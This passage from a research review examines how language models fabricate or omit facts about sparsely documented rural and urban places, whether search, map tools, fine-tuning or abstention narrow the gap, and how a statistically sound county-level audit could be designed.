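In the restaurant study, which compares five cities, Chen and colleagues repeated their open-ended requests with a version of GPT-6 Luna that could search the web. The fabrication rate fell significantly in only two cities. The omission rate fell in none of the five and was significantly higher in three, perhaps because a search for restaurants in an area tends to return the same lists of popular ones.

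Neighbourhoods where the model invented many restaurants without search still tended to have many invented ones with search. The correlation between rates with and without search was 0.88 for fabrications and 0.93 for omissions. These correlations don't show whether the gap between neighbourhoods changed size. If search had halved the fabrication rate everywhere, from 40 to 20 per cent in one neighbourhood and from 20 to 10 per cent in another, the correlation would be perfect, but the gap would have shrunk from 20 points to 10. A reduction that large is unlikely in the three cities where the average rate did not fall significantly.

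The test may understate the benefit of search because its main reference data dates from 2024, so a real restaurant that opened in 2025 counts as invented even if the search finds it. But when the same researchers gave the models a list of real restaurants, invented names practically disappeared. Directories with such lists are online for all five cities, so either the search did not find them or the model did not keep to the search results.

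### What a search returns instead

Most errors with search arise because the search doesn't find a useful page. Suzgun and colleagues had three language models sort 1,497 wrong answers by cause. The search had found nothing useful in 38.8 per cent of cases and a page on the same subject with different details in 32.7 per cent, which together make up 71.5 per cent of the errors. Misreading the right page accounted for 3.3 per cent. All three models agreed on the cause in only about half the cases, so the exact shares are uncertain, but the difference between search failures and misreadings is too large for that to matter much.

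Searches that found nothing useful were often about very local details. Typical examples in Hindi were incidents in villages, decisions by local officials and remarks by people whom the English-language press had not covered. A rural American county also has many facts that only one local source has reported, though it doesn't have the language problem.

When a model doesn't find a detail, it may make a reasonable guess. One question was about a councillor in Tumbler Ridge, a small town in British Columbia, who waited during a school lockdown for news of a family member. The BBC reported that the news came after 17:00. Gemini 3 Pro did not find this detail. It inferred from the reported length of the lockdown that the news must have come at about 15:30, and cited four sources for its answer.

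When a search finds a page with slightly different facts, the problem can be harder to notice than when it finds nothing. A BBC Hindi article put India's share of the world's merchant seafarers at 7 per cent, but the models found English pages that put it at 10 to 12 per cent. Suzgun and colleagues describe such answers as "globally plausible but locally wrong". The English figure might be right, since the answers were checked only against the BBC article. The error would be clearer if a search for a county clinic's fees returned the state health department's page and the model accurately quoted a standard fee that the clinic doesn't charge.

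English Wikipedia was the most cited site in answers to the Hindi questions, ahead of every Hindi-language outlet. Kerche, Hafner and colleagues (2026) found a similar preference for outside sources in *Web search in Latin America*, a study of news from nine countries. They asked three search engines and four language models with search a question about each of 1,901 events from April and May 2025, and varied the user's language and location.

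When users in the country asked in the local language, 41.3 per cent of the news outlets the search engines returned were domestic. Every language model returned a smaller share, by 3.6 percentage points for GPT-4o mini, 9.2 for Claude 3.5 Haiku, 9.5 for Grok 3 and 11.6 for Perplexity Sonar. The results for other users were mixed. For people in the country who asked in English, the domestic share was 5.9 points higher from GPT-4o mini than from the search engines, but 7.6 points lower from Grok 3.

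Kerche and colleagues also measured how much the systems relied on the same few outlets for events in one country. Their measure is the number of equally used outlets that would produce the same overlap. For local users, it was 16 for GPT-4o mini, 18 for Perplexity, 24 for Google, 29 for Claude, 42 for Grok and 54 for Bing. Two of the language models, Claude and Grok, drew on a wider range of outlets than Google did, so the results are more mixed than the paper's title suggests.

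The study measured where sources came from, not correctness, and a foreign news agency can report an event more accurately than a domestic newspaper. "Domestic" is also much broader than "local": a São Paulo newspaper counts as a domestic source for an event in a remote Amazonian town. The study excluded events with fewer than five mentions in its news database, so the least reported ones are missing. Developers have since replaced the models with better ones.

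The domestic share also varied between countries, which is more relevant to sparsely documented places. It tended to be higher where more websites use the country's own domain, such as .br for Brazil. It exceeded 50 per cent on every system only in Brazil and Argentina. Countries that publish less online get more of their own news from abroad, through both search engines and language models.

Publishers' restrictions on AI companies can also keep a model from using a source. The BBC tries to stop AI companies from copying its pages without permission, and Claude 4.5 Sonnet never cited it in the February test. The model still answered 90 per cent of the questions correctly, presumably because other sites carried the same facts. If the only newspaper in a remote county imposes similar restrictions, there may be no other site with the same facts.

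Users can't tell from links whether a search succeeded. GPT-5 cited at least one page in 97.8 per cent of its responses but ranked fifth of the six models for accuracy. For the European Broadcasting Union's *News Integrity in AI Assistants*, journalists at public broadcasters evaluated more than 3,000 responses. A third had serious sourcing problems and a fifth had major accuracy issues. These problems appeared in every language and territory, so good documentation does not prevent them.

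Search also does little to correct mistakes in a question. When Suzgun and colleagues inserted a false detail into questions about US and Canadian news, the accuracy of four models fell from between 88 and 96 per cent to between 19 and 70 per cent. Someone who asks for the Saturday hours of a clinic that closed last year is making this kind of mistake. In a remote county, a search may find only the old website, which seems to confirm that the clinic is still open.

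### What there is to find

Web search can only find information that someone has published online. Many US counties have at most one news outlet, and once a county's only newspaper has closed, a search for recent events there can find only official notices, social media posts and coverage from outlets elsewhere. If the newspaper's website also goes offline, its older articles may be lost.

Some local sources exist online but are hard to find. Gao and colleagues note that search engines rarely index county newsletters, local forum threads and municipal reports completely. The formats are inconsistent, and a model often has to piece the answer together from several documents. This is one reason a search may help with a county's median income, which is in a national table, but not with the outcome of last month's council meeting.

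Other local sources are becoming less reliable. Suzgun and colleagues cite an audit of 1,500 American newspapers which found that AI had written at least part of about 9 per cent of new articles. Smaller local outlets used AI more, and newspapers rarely disclosed its use. If a model invents a detail in one of these articles, another model can find the article and cite it as evidence. Kerche and colleagues add that outlets left out of AI search results may lose visitors and therefore income, which would leave less local reporting to find.

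For opening hours, fees and local rules, the main source is usually the website of the county, town or clinic. Live search can find information newer than a model's training data, but only if the office has updated its website. The schedule may also be in a scanned notice that the search software can't read. If an outdated official website is the only page about a remote clinic, the system will probably give the old hours with a link to that site. None of these search tests measured how often this happens in rural counties compared with cities.

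Standard retrieval also has trouble with questions about what is nearby, because it looks for similar text. *Network-based Spatial Context Retrieval for Open-weight LLMs* points out that the information most relevant to a place depends on what is close to it and reachable from it. The nearest clinic to a village may be in the next county, and its website may never mention the village. A text search could easily miss that clinic and return one two hours away whose page uses the same words as the question.

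Map software avoids this problem because it can calculate distances. *LimoBench* (Choudhary, Peng and colleagues, 2026) contains 82 questions about West Lafayette, a university town in Indiana, such as which five supermarkets are nearest to a certain school and how far it is by bicycle from an education centre to a church. The researchers gave the models tools for looking up places, searching an area and planning routes with OpenStreetMap data. GPT-6 Luna's accuracy rose from 3.1 per cent without the tools to 99.3 per cent with them, at 2.2 times the cost. Across a broader set of models, accuracy with the tools ranged from 92.2 to 100 per cent.

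Tool design matters a great deal. Two rival sets of tools were good at finding a place's coordinates but worse at planning routes and listing what is in an area. *Network-based Spatial Context Retrieval* describes an older test, MapEval, in which 30 models answered 700 map questions about 180 cities, in some cases with access to map services. No model got more than 67 per cent right, and people scored at least 20 points higher than any of them.

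Map tools could also reduce the gap between places, since any gap would be small if good tools brought accuracy close to 100 per cent everywhere. In a preliminary test without tools, GPT-6 Luna and Gemini 3.8 Flash generally made larger errors in West Lafayette and Indianapolis than in Chicago and New York when matching places with coordinates. The test had only ten questions per task in each city, so it is weak evidence of a gap.

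This depends on the map being equally complete everywhere, and it often isn't. *GPSBench* (2026), a test of how well models understand coordinates, warns that GeoNames, a widely used database of place names, favours urban areas. Truong and colleagues found that where Google Maps lacks road data, it may give a route that differs from the one a traveller took, or no route at all. A clinic that is on the map may still have missing or outdated opening hours.

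A test like *LimoBench* can't detect such omissions, because Choudhary and colleagues took the correct answers from the same map that the tools search. If nobody has added a pharmacy to OpenStreetMap, it will be missing from both the model's answer and the answer key. The model could then send someone to a pharmacy ten miles further away and still get full marks. West Lafayette had 494 mapped places in 35.7 square kilometres, but a remote county might have only a handful of its businesses on the map, and a model with the same tools could still score 99 per cent there.

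## Do newer models, added local data or selective answering reduce the gap?

A new model can be more accurate about every place and still leave the gap between places as wide as before. In their restaurant study, Chen and colleagues gave the same requests to four models, an older and a newer one each from OpenAI and Google.

| Models | Fabrication rate, per cent | Omission rate, per cent |
|---|---|---|
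| GPT-4o-mini → GPT-6 Luna | 35.2 → 24.3 | 97.7 → 91.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash → Gemini 3.8 Flash | 31.7 → 23.5 | 95.3 → 90.4 |

Omission rates understate the newer models' improvement. GPT-6 Luna mentioned 8.9 per cent of the real restaurants, nearly four times as many as GPT-4o-mini, and Gemini 3.8 Flash mentioned about twice as many as its predecessor. But almost a quarter of the names the newer models gave still matched no real restaurant.

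These figures are averages across neighbourhoods, so they show that accuracy rose but not whether the gap shrank. The gap in percentage points would shrink if every neighbourhood's fabrication rate fell by the same proportion, but it would grow if only the busy neighbourhoods improved.

The study's regression can't show whether thin documentation affects newer models less, because it pools all five models and estimates a single effect for each neighbourhood characteristic. A separate regression for each model would show this.

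### Larger models and later versions

Model size made little difference in *LocalBench*, the test of questions about US counties. On the non-numerical questions, the Qwen3 model with 235 billion parameters did no better than the one with 14 billion. But the larger model uses only about 22 billion of its parameters for each word, so the two are closer in effective size than their total parameter counts suggest.

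Gao and colleagues conclude that the design of current language models is poorly suited to local knowledge. A simpler explanation is that the Qwen models probably all learned from similar text. If a fact about a county is missing from that text, extra parameters can't supply it. Larger models did do better in the trivia study by Kandpal and colleagues, but those researchers could count documents that contained the facts.

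Later versions did not always do better. GPT-4.1 scored 14 points higher than GPT-4o on the non-numerical questions, while Claude Sonnet 4 scored 4 points lower than Claude Sonnet 3.7. Part of GPT-4.1's gain may come from more recent training data, since many of the questions concern events in 2024 and 2025.

The *LocalBench* scores are weak evidence of how accurate models are in late 2026, because developers have since replaced every model it tested. The finding about size may stay true for longer, since a larger model still has to learn about small counties from text, but the evidence for it comes from one family of models. No published study seems to have compared how accurate the strongest models of late 2026 are about rural and urban places.

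A more recent international test, *MultiGlobeQA* (Böckling, Nosova and colleagues, 2026), still found gaps. It has 46,060 questions, such as how far apart two towns are, about places in 201 countries and territories. The researchers tested nine models, including Gemini 3 Flash and both older and newer versions of Qwen and Gemma. Most of the models were less accurate about low-income countries when they answered from memory. When the researchers supplied the facts needed for each calculation, the gap widened, and all nine models were less accurate about those countries.

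The opposite happened when models checked news claims against the right article. The questions in *MultiGlobeQA* mostly test calculation, and without the numbers a model fails on them for every country, which leaves little room for a gap. The mix of questions may also differ between income groups, because about 6,900 questions come from a collection of largely American data, on subjects such as natural hazards and health, that has no equivalent for poor countries.

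Kulkarni and Vaideeswaran found that letting a model reason at length before answering always improved its overall factual accuracy in their test of lists of facts. This doesn't show whether the differences between continents shrank.

### Training a model on map data

Developers can also try to add the missing facts to a model through extra training. Wang and colleagues, who tested models on Beijing, London, New York and three poorer cities, did this with small open models. They took places, areas and roads from OpenStreetMap and a business database and turned them into short questions and answers. In a question about what kind of business a certain ramen restaurant in Beijing is, "noodle restaurant" is labeled as factual and "fast food restaurant" as hallucinated. They also had a large model invent plausible names for places that don't exist, to teach the small models which places do.

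Their method adapts Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO), which trains a model on separate answers labelled good or bad. Other methods need a good and a bad answer to the same question. Leaving out constant weights, training tries to raise these two values:

value of a factual answer = σ(β(r − z))

value of a hallucinated answer = σ(β(z − r))

Here r measures how much more probable the answer has become since training began, on a logarithmic scale. The baseline z measures how far the model has drifted overall from its original behaviour, and σ converts any number to a value between 0 and 1. Training therefore rewards the model for making factual answers more probable and hallucinated ones less probable.

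The setting β controls how soon the value levels off. If r − z is 10 for a factual answer, the value is 0.73 when β is 0.1 and 0.99 when β is 0.5. With β at 0.5, further training on that answer can barely raise the value.

Ordinary KTO uses one β for all the training data. Wang and colleagues first measured how well the model could tell true statements from false ones. It did worst on whether a place exists, better on how places relate to each other and best on attributes such as a road's length. Their DynamicKTO sets β to 0.1, 0.3 and 0.5 for these three types, respectively, so the model can change most where it is weakest.

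The table shows the results for Llama-3.1-8B on questions about Beijing that included a "cannot determine" option.

| Type of question | Before training, per cent | Best ordinary KTO, per cent | DynamicKTO, per cent | Random guessing, per cent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Which places exist | 40.5 | 43.3 | 57.2 | 29.7 |
| How places relate | 36.2 | 39.1 | 42.6 | 27.8 |
| Attributes of places | 28.4 | 30.0 | 46.0 | 23.2 |
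| Overall | 35.1 | 37.5 | 48.6 | 26.9 |

The 29.6 per cent improvement reported in the paper's abstract is relative to the best ordinary KTO result and amounts to 11 percentage points. Ordinary fine-tuning on text about cities did not help (34.5 per cent). DynamicKTO lowered the model's score on a widely used test of general knowledge from 69.2 to 63.8 per cent.

Some of Llama's improvement at identifying which places in Beijing exist may come from learning to recognise the style of the false names rather than from knowledge of the city, because the same large model invented those names for both the training data and the test. The researchers did keep the test questions out of the training data.

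Wang and colleagues tested only models without this training on Cairo, Kabul and Sucre, so the result shows higher accuracy in one well-documented city but doesn't show that the gap shrank. Training on maps could even widen the gap, because a city with detailed maps provides plenty of training examples, while volunteers may have mapped only the main roads and landmarks of a remote district. The district would have to be mapped in more detail before this training could close the gap.

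### Asking residents

Residents know many facts that aren't on any map or website. In *Collective Narrative Grounding*, Gao and colleagues designed a way to collect this knowledge and tried the first part at their three workshops in Atlanta. They projected a large satellite image onto a table and asked participants about their favourite spots and particular events there. Facilitators treated the residents as the experts and let them add to or dispute each other's stories.

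The next step is to transcribe the recordings and split them into short records, which researchers and residents check. Each record contains the full story, its place and time, a pseudonym for the speaker and any factual claims. For example, one participant described walking home from a festival through mud for almost an hour because there were no proper sidewalks. Other residents can confirm or dispute the claim about the sidewalks. In the proposed system, a chatbot would retrieve and cite relevant records. Residents could use a dashboard to correct or withdraw stories and see which answers had used them.

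The stories contained the missing facts for most of the questions that GPT-5 had failed to answer fully, but the researchers did not ask those questions again with the stories supplied, so they did not measure how much their solution improves the answers. A chatbot would also have to find the right story among thousands, which search often fails to do.

Whether the approach would narrow the gap depends on which communities take part. Holding three workshops in each of the 1,958 nonmetro counties would mean almost 5,900 in total. People could also send in stories by phone, but OpenStreetMap's history suggests that volunteers don't necessarily fill the gaps in rural counties. Stories are also unlikely to include a clinic's opening hours, which the clinic could publish more cheaply itself.

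The paper raises several objections to its own proposal. People with free time or institutional backing may contribute the most, so their version of a neighbourhood could become the official one. Residents may disagree about who owns the collection and who settles disputes. A detailed story is more useful than a vague one but also makes its teller easier to identify. The risk is probably greater in a county of 2,000 people, where a date and a road name may be enough to identify someone.

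Residents may also change their minds about consent, since a story that felt harmless in a workshop may seem risky when a chatbot repeats it to strangers. If the chatbot only retrieves stories, deleting the record solves the problem. But the paper also suggests using the stories to train local models, and deleting a record doesn't remove what a model has already learned from it. Residents would need to know this before they agree to take part.

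The same concerns apply to text that people have already posted online. In *LocalBench*, Gao and colleagues warn against using a community's knowledge without consent or compensation. They consider this especially serious for Reddit posts, yet 4,000 of their own test questions come from local Reddit forums. They recommend community advisory boards, shared benefits and an opt-in system.

### Deciding when to answer

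A system can also give fewer wrong answers by answering only when it has suitable evidence. *GeoRisk-RAG*, the wildfire system built by Ravi and colleagues, does this by comparing the place in the question with the place each retrieved passage is about.

The system first picks out the place names and matches them to entries in Wikidata. The entries form a hierarchy. Portland, for example, is in Multnomah County, which is in Oregon, which is in the Pacific Northwest, which is in the United States. The distance between two places is the number of steps up from each of them to the smallest area that contains both. The system ranks the passages by distance, breaks ties by similarity of wording and keeps the best six.

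Distance decides which passages come first, but the response depends on how the places are related. For a question about Oregon, the rules work like this:

| The passage is about | Distance | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Oregon | 0 | Answer |
| Portland | 2 | Answer with a warning that the information is more local |
| The United States | 2 | Answer with a warning that the information is more general |
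| Washington State | 2 | Abstain |

The test included about 220 questions whose answers depend on location. With ordinary retrieval, the system confidently answered about 21 of them (9.5 per cent) from unsuitable passages, compared with two (0.9 per cent) for *GeoRisk-RAG*. *GeoRisk-RAG* also had a higher share of correct answers (76.1 per cent, compared with 67.9) and rarely abstained when it had enough information (3.0 per cent). It attached warnings to 19.5 per cent of its answers. A language model scored the answers, but two people who compared unlabelled answers to 50 questions also preferred *GeoRisk-RAG*'s about 70 per cent of the time.

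A much simpler rule, requiring the passage to name the place, reduced confident answers from unsuitable passages to 2.3 per cent. But only 61.5 per cent of the answers under this rule were correct, perhaps because it excluded useful passages about the wider area.

Ravi and colleagues don't report separate results for urban and rural places, but several parts of the design probably work less well for small places. The system relies on Wikidata and uses the larger surrounding area if it can't identify a place. When several places share a name, it first looks for a state or other clue in the text. If that doesn't settle the question, it chooses the place with the most people or, failing that, the one with the most pages on Wikipedia and related sites. A resident of a small Washington County who doesn't name the state could get information about a bigger one. The researchers say a working version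 would ask the user which place they meant.

The warnings reduce the harm from missing local documents. One question was about new ways to detect wildfires early in Albuquerque, on which the system had no documents. The other systems abstained, but *GeoRisk-RAG* gave information about New Mexico and noted that this information applied to the whole state. This works for advice that is the same across a state, but not for local details such as a clinic's hours.

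### Who goes without an answer

When a system abstains mostly on questions about sparsely documented places, residents there get fewer wrong answers but also fewer right ones. For example, a model might be asked 100 questions about a city and 100 about a remote county. It has high confidence in 80 of its city answers and 30 of its county answers, and 90 per cent of these are right. Of its remaining answers, half are right for the city and 40 per cent for the county.

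| Rule | Place | Right | Wrong | Unanswered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always answer | City | 82 | 18 | 0 |
| Always answer | Remote county | 55 | 45 | 0 |
| Answer only if sure | City | 72 | 8 | 20 |
| Answer only if sure | Remote county | 27 | 3 | 70 |

Abstention widens the gap in correct answers from 27 points to 45. But if each wrong answer cancels out a right one, as in the *AA-Omniscience* score, the city scores 64 with or without abstention while the county rises from 10 to 24, so the gap shrinks from 54 points to 40. The second measure makes more sense when a wrong answer means a wasted forty-mile drive to a clinic. For someone choosing a place to eat, a wrong guess may do little harm, and 70 unanswered questions would make the model nearly useless.

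The example also assumes that the model states more confidence when it is right than when it is wrong. *LocalBench* compared models' stated confidence with whether their non-numerical answers were right. The correlation was 0.43 for GPT-4o and 0.29 for GPT-4.1, where 1 would be a perfect match. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, the most accurate model without search, it was −0.09, so a rule based on its stated confidence would have held back right answers about as often as wrong ones. Newer models' stated confidence may match their accuracy better, but a single cut-off is fair to different places only if the same stated confidence means the same accuracy in each.

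Letting a model abstain can lower its accuracy even for a well-documented city. When Wang and colleagues added the "cannot determine" option to their questions about Beijing, GPT-4o's accuracy fell from about 44 to 28 per cent. Some of the lost correct answers would have been lucky guesses, since random guessing scores 36 per cent on the original questions.

Some evidence suggests that models abstain more often on questions about poorer regions. *Global AI Bias Audit for Technical Governance* (2026) tested Llama-3 8B, a small and now outdated model, with questions about countries, and only 11.4 per cent of its responses gave a fact. Refusals were most common relative to facts for Sub-Saharan Africa, South Asia, Latin America and the Caribbean, and the island countries of Oceania. The audit didn't check whether the facts were right, so it can't show how many errors the refusals prevented.

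A model that abstains is more useful if it refers the user to another source, but it needs the right contact details. The phone number of a remote county's health department may be as poorly documented as its clinic's hours, and a model that abstains on the hours could still invent the number.

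## How could the gaps be audited systematically?

No published study seems to have asked models the same everyday questions about a random sample of rural and urban places and checked all the answers. *LocalBench* includes rural counties but gives no separate scores for them, the restaurant study covers only five big cities, and most election tests cover a few states. An audit could combine their methods. For US counties, it might work like this:

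1. List every county in the census, including those with incomplete statistics.
2. Record each county's rurality, poverty, racial composition and text footprint, and draw a random sample from each type of county.
3. Write about ten questions that make sense in every county.
4. Get the right answers from the offices and businesses concerned, and note the date.
5. Put every question to each model several times, with and without search.
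6. Mark each answer as correct, wrong or an abstention.
7. Compare the groups of counties, first as they are and then with other differences held equal.

Establishing the correct answers takes more work than querying the models. Asking six models ten questions about each of 148 counties, four times with search and four times without, comes to about 71,000 queries. That is manageable, since Chen and colleagues made nearly seven times as many open-ended requests about restaurants. But the auditors would also have to establish 1,480 facts, which at ten minutes each would take almost 250 hours of telephone calls.

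### Choosing places and questions

*LocalBench* is biased towards well-documented counties. An audit can avoid this by sampling from all 3,144 counties and, when a figure is missing, replacing the question instead of the county. To include villages and neighbourhoods, auditors could use a gazetteer, an index of place names. Some gazetteers over-represent urban areas, so a census list is safer where one exists.

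A simple random sample would contain very few counties of some types. Dividing counties in two on each of the four characteristics makes 16 groups, and some of these, such as well-documented, poor, majority-minority rural counties, may contain only a handful of counties. Auditors can sample the rare types more heavily and weight the results to correct for this.

For their study of news searches in Latin America, Kerche and colleagues took the 200 most-mentioned and the 200 least-mentioned events in a news database for each of nine countries, which guaranteed a wide range of coverage. But they only included events with at least five mentions, and a similar cut-off in an audit would remove the least-mentioned places, which matter most.

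To measure how much text exists about a county, auditors could count the pages in an open web crawl that mention both the county and its state. It would be better to count only pages that also contain a word such as "clinic" or "courthouse", because a rural county can have plenty of census text and almost nothing about its services.

Official tables are the easiest source of questions. Gao and colleagues did not quality-check their statistical questions, because the tables give an answer in the same form for every county. These questions are easy to compare across counties, but few residents need to know what share of the cropland is fertilised.

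Residents can say what people ask, and they notice mistakes that outsiders would miss. But a question that matters in one county may have no equivalent in another, and residents can disagree about the answer. Recruiting them for workshops like those in Atlanta is also slow.

A language model can also write questions from local news, as one did from the other sources used in *LocalBench*. To check those questions, Gao and colleagues trained a program on 473 examples that two graduate researchers had labelled. Such a program can learn to identify questions with a single factual answer, but not which questions people in the county would want to ask.

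An audit would probably work best if residents of a dozen very different counties suggested questions and the auditors kept those that have an answer in every county. Such questions could include the election office's telephone number, the days the nearest public clinic opens and whether the county landfill accepts old tyres. Staff in each sampled county would supply the answers, and residents of some of those counties would check them.

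Some questions will still be easier to guess for rural counties. Auditors can measure this by asking the model the same questions about an unnamed county, such as "a rural county in Ohio". Suppose it gets 30 per cent right for unnamed rural counties and 10 per cent for unnamed urban ones, but 55 per cent for both when the questions name the county. The accuracy for named counties is equal, but the name added 25 points for rural counties and 45 for urban ones, so the model knows much more about the urban ones.

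### How many questions are enough?

Suppose a model answers 50 per cent of questions correctly for urban counties and 40 per cent for rural ones. A small audit could easily miss this gap by chance. Researchers usually aim for 80 per cent power, which means that four out of five audits would detect the gap if it were real. The number of questions needed in each group is:

n = (1.96 × √(2p(1 − p)) + 0.84 × √(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)))² / (p₁ − p₂)²

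Here p₁ and p₂ are the two accuracies and p is their average. The 1.96 comes from the usual 5 per cent significance level and the 0.84 from the 80 per cent power. For accuracies of 50 and 40 per cent, n is about 390. *evalci* (Chandrahas, 2026) describes free software that does this kind of calculation.

The formula assumes that every question is independent, as it would be if the audit asked one question about each of 390 counties. Asking ten questions about each county saves effort, but ten questions about one county provide less information than one question about each of ten. If a model knows where a county's clinic is, it is more likely to know the clinic's hours too. To allow for this, auditors multiply n by:

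1 + (k − 1) × ρ

Here k is the number of questions per county and ρ is the correlation between answers about the same county. With ten questions per county and a correlation of 0.1, the multiplier is 1.9, so the audit needs about 735 questions per group, or 74 counties. The table gives the exact results for this gap and two others.

| Accuracy in the two groups, per cent | Independent questions per group | Questions per group, ten per county | Counties per group |
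|---|---|---|---|
| 50 and 40 | 388 | 736 | 74 |
| 50 and 45 | 1,565 | 2,973 | 298 |
| 98 and 94 | 376 | 714 | 72 |

Detecting a 5-point gap takes roughly four times as many questions as detecting a 10-point gap. But detecting a 4-point gap between 98 and 94 per cent takes no more questions than detecting a 10-point gap in the middle of the scale, because scores near 100 per cent vary less by chance. An audit large enough to detect that 10-point gap would therefore still be useful if models became very accurate.

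The correlation of 0.1 is an assumption, and the real figure could be much higher. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, examined a reading test with about 16 questions on each passage. Accounting for this grouping tripled the standard error, which measures how much a score varies by chance, and implies a correlation of about 0.5. If answers about the same county were that closely correlated, an audit with ten questions per county would need 2,130 questions across 213 counties in each group to detect the 10-point gap. A pilot in 20 or 30 counties would roughly estimate the correlation before the auditors spend money on the rest.

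Repeating questions doesn't make up for having too few counties. *A Scalable Entity-Based Framework for Auditing Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) had about 2 billion data points, enough to make almost any difference look statistically significant. It avoided this problem by averaging each entity's scores before testing for differences. An audit of places could do the same by giving each county one average score, so that 74 counties would count as 74 observations however many queries the auditors send.

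An audit that makes more comparisons will produce more false alarms. Comparing six models, each with and without search, on four characteristics gives 48 comparisons. At the 5 per cent level, two or three would probably look significant even if no gaps existed. A common remedy, Holm's method, ranks the results from strongest to weakest. The strongest has to pass a threshold of 5 per cent divided by 48, the next 5 per cent divided by 47, and so on until one fails. That result and all the weaker ones count as not significant.

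Chandrahas applied this method to published scores for nine models on a test of 14,042 questions. Three of the eight differences between neighbouring models in the ranking, all between 0.8 and 1.3 points, were not significant. An audit with a few thousand questions gives even less basis for ranking counties or models that are a point or two apart.

An audit that finds no gap should also report how large a gap it could have missed. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026) found no racial or sex bias in how models rated patients' pain. It proposes that such audits publish, with the result, the smallest difference they could reliably detect and the noise floor, which is the difference that appears by chance when nothing relevant has changed.

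Auditors can estimate how large a gap chance alone would produce by splitting the urban counties at random into two groups and comparing the model's accuracy on each. With 74 counties in each group, ten questions per county, a correlation of 0.1 between answers about the same county and accuracy of around 50 per cent, 95 per cent of these chance gaps would be smaller than 7 points. A measured gap of 5 points between rural and urban counties would then be weak evidence of a real difference.

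### When the answer key is worse for some places

Poor reference data can create an apparent gap in accuracy where none exists. Suppose a model names 100 restaurants in a city and 100 in a rural area, and invents 20 in each. The reference list omits 5 per cent of the real restaurants in the city and 20 per cent in the rural area. If the real restaurants the model named are missing at those same rates, an audit that treats every unlisted restaurant as invented would count 24 inventions in the city and 36 in the rural area.

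| | City | Rural area |
|---|---|---|
| Invented | 20 | 20 |
| Real, but missing from the list | 4 | 16 |
| Real and on the list | 76 | 64 |
| Measured fabrication rate, per cent | 24 | 36 |

The auditors would report a 12-point gap that comes entirely from the list. A larger sample would only make them more confident in the wrong result.

If the auditors know how complete the list is, they can correct for it:

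true fabrication rate = 1 − (1 − measured rate) / completeness

For the rural area, this gives 1 − 0.64 / 0.80, or 20 per cent. Someone could estimate the list's completeness by walking or driving round a few sampled areas and checking whether the restaurants there are on it.

However, the correction assumes that the restaurants a model names are as likely to be on the list as any others. Models tend to name better-known restaurants, which are probably on the list more often. If the list had 90 per cent of the real rural restaurants that the model named, but only 80 per cent of all those in the area, the measured rate would be 28 per cent and the "corrected" rate only 10 per cent.

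Checking the unmatched names directly is safer. In the example, 16 of the 36 unmatched rural names belong to real restaurants, compared with 4 of the 24 in the city. Asking local people about a random half of the unmatched names in each area would reveal most of the problem.

An incomplete list can also make the omission rate look too low. Suppose a rural area has 100 restaurants, 80 of them on the list, and the model names 40, all on the list. The measured omission rate is 50 per cent, but the true rate is 60 per cent. An audit that uses an incomplete list could thus overstate how many rural restaurants a model invents and understate how many it leaves out.

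The best reference for opening hours and fees is usually the clinic or office itself. Its website may be out of date, and if the model's search finds the same page, the auditors will mark the wrong hours as correct. Calling avoids this problem, but the auditors need to query the models in the same week. If they call in January and query the models in June, they may misgrade answers about any clinic that has changed its hours in between.

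### Marking the answers

A language model used as a judge can mark thousands of answers cheaply, but its mistakes affect the measured gap. Suppose the true accuracy is 90 per cent for cities and 70 per cent for rural counties, and the judge rejects 5 per cent of correct answers and accepts 10 per cent of wrong ones. The measured scores are then 86.5 and 69.5 per cent, so the measured gap is 17 points instead of 20, even though the judge's error rates are the same for both groups.

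A judge that makes more mistakes about one group can make the gap look larger or smaller than it is, and a good overall score can hide this. A judge that agreed with human markers on 149 of 150 urban answers and 43 of 50 rural ones would score 96 per cent overall, the same as the judge in *LocalBench*. Auditors should have people mark a sample of answers from each group and publish the agreement rate for each group.

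The auditors should also write rules for marking partial answers before they see any results. The answer "I don't know the clinic's hours, but here is the health department's number" is an abstention on the hours. If the number is wrong, though, the answer should count as wrong, because it sends the resident to the wrong office.

Recording correct answers, wrong answers and abstentions separately lets readers apply their own penalty for errors. A count of refusals alone, like the one in *Global AI Bias Audit for Technical Governance*, can't show whether the refusals helped users.

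### Search, location and repeated answers

To find out whether search narrows the gap, auditors should ask each question with and without search and compare the two answers. Miller recommends this paired comparison for two models, and it works equally well for two versions of one system. If the scores with and without search have equal variance and a correlation of 0.5, pairing halves the variance of the measured change. Detecting a 10-point change in the gap then takes about as many questions as detecting a 10-point gap.

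Auditors also need to account for the user's location, because a search tool used from an office in Chicago may favour pages from Chicago even when the question names a county in Montana. Kerche and colleagues dealt with this by imitating local people, members of the diaspora, tourists and foreign readers across 49,207 requests.

An audit of counties could use two settings. One would say that the user is in the county, which is closer to what residents experience. The other would give no location, which avoids assumptions about the user.

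Models can give different answers to the same question, so the result of a single run depends partly on chance. Repeating each question reduces this variation, but not the variation that comes from which questions the auditors happened to choose. In Miller's example, the questions range evenly from those a model never gets right to those it always does. Asking each one four times halves the total variance. Asking six times reduces it by five ninths, and no number of repeats can reduce it by more than two thirds, so four runs would be enough for most purposes.

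A model's temperature controls how randomly it picks its words. Setting it to zero, as Gao and colleagues did in *LocalBench*, makes the answers hardly vary. Miller advises against this unless users get the same setting, because it can change what the test measures. Suppose a model gives the right clinic hours 60 per cent of the time for one county and 40 per cent for another. At a temperature of zero it picks the most likely answer, which could be right every time for the first county and wrong every time for the second, so the test would show a 100-point gap instead of a 20-point one.

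The format of the answers can also matter. The study of pain ratings used short answers in a fixed format, which may have kept bias out, so longer answers still need testing, according to the study. The names-only answers in the restaurant study likewise could not include warnings. An audit meant to describe what residents see should let the chatbot answer as it normally would.

*Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* also recommends a separate audit for each version of a system that people use. A free chatbot, a paid one and the version programmers connect to may use different models, search tools and hidden instructions. A county that uses a model to answer questions on its help page has created another version, and the developer's audit results may not apply to it.

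All of these versions change, sometimes without a new name. *Not in My Backyard* (2025), which uses models to track attitudes to homelessness, repeats its audit whenever the model, the instructions or the categories change, and at least every three months if the results feed a public dashboard. For local facts, auditors would also have to update the answer key each time.

Reusing questions makes it easier to see whether a gap is shrinking, but only if the questions stay private. Once the auditors publish them, later models may learn the answers in training, and a model with search may find the answer key. Scores would then rise for every county in the audit even though accuracy on other counties had not improved. One solution is to keep some questions secret, publish the rest and add a new set each year.

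### People or places?

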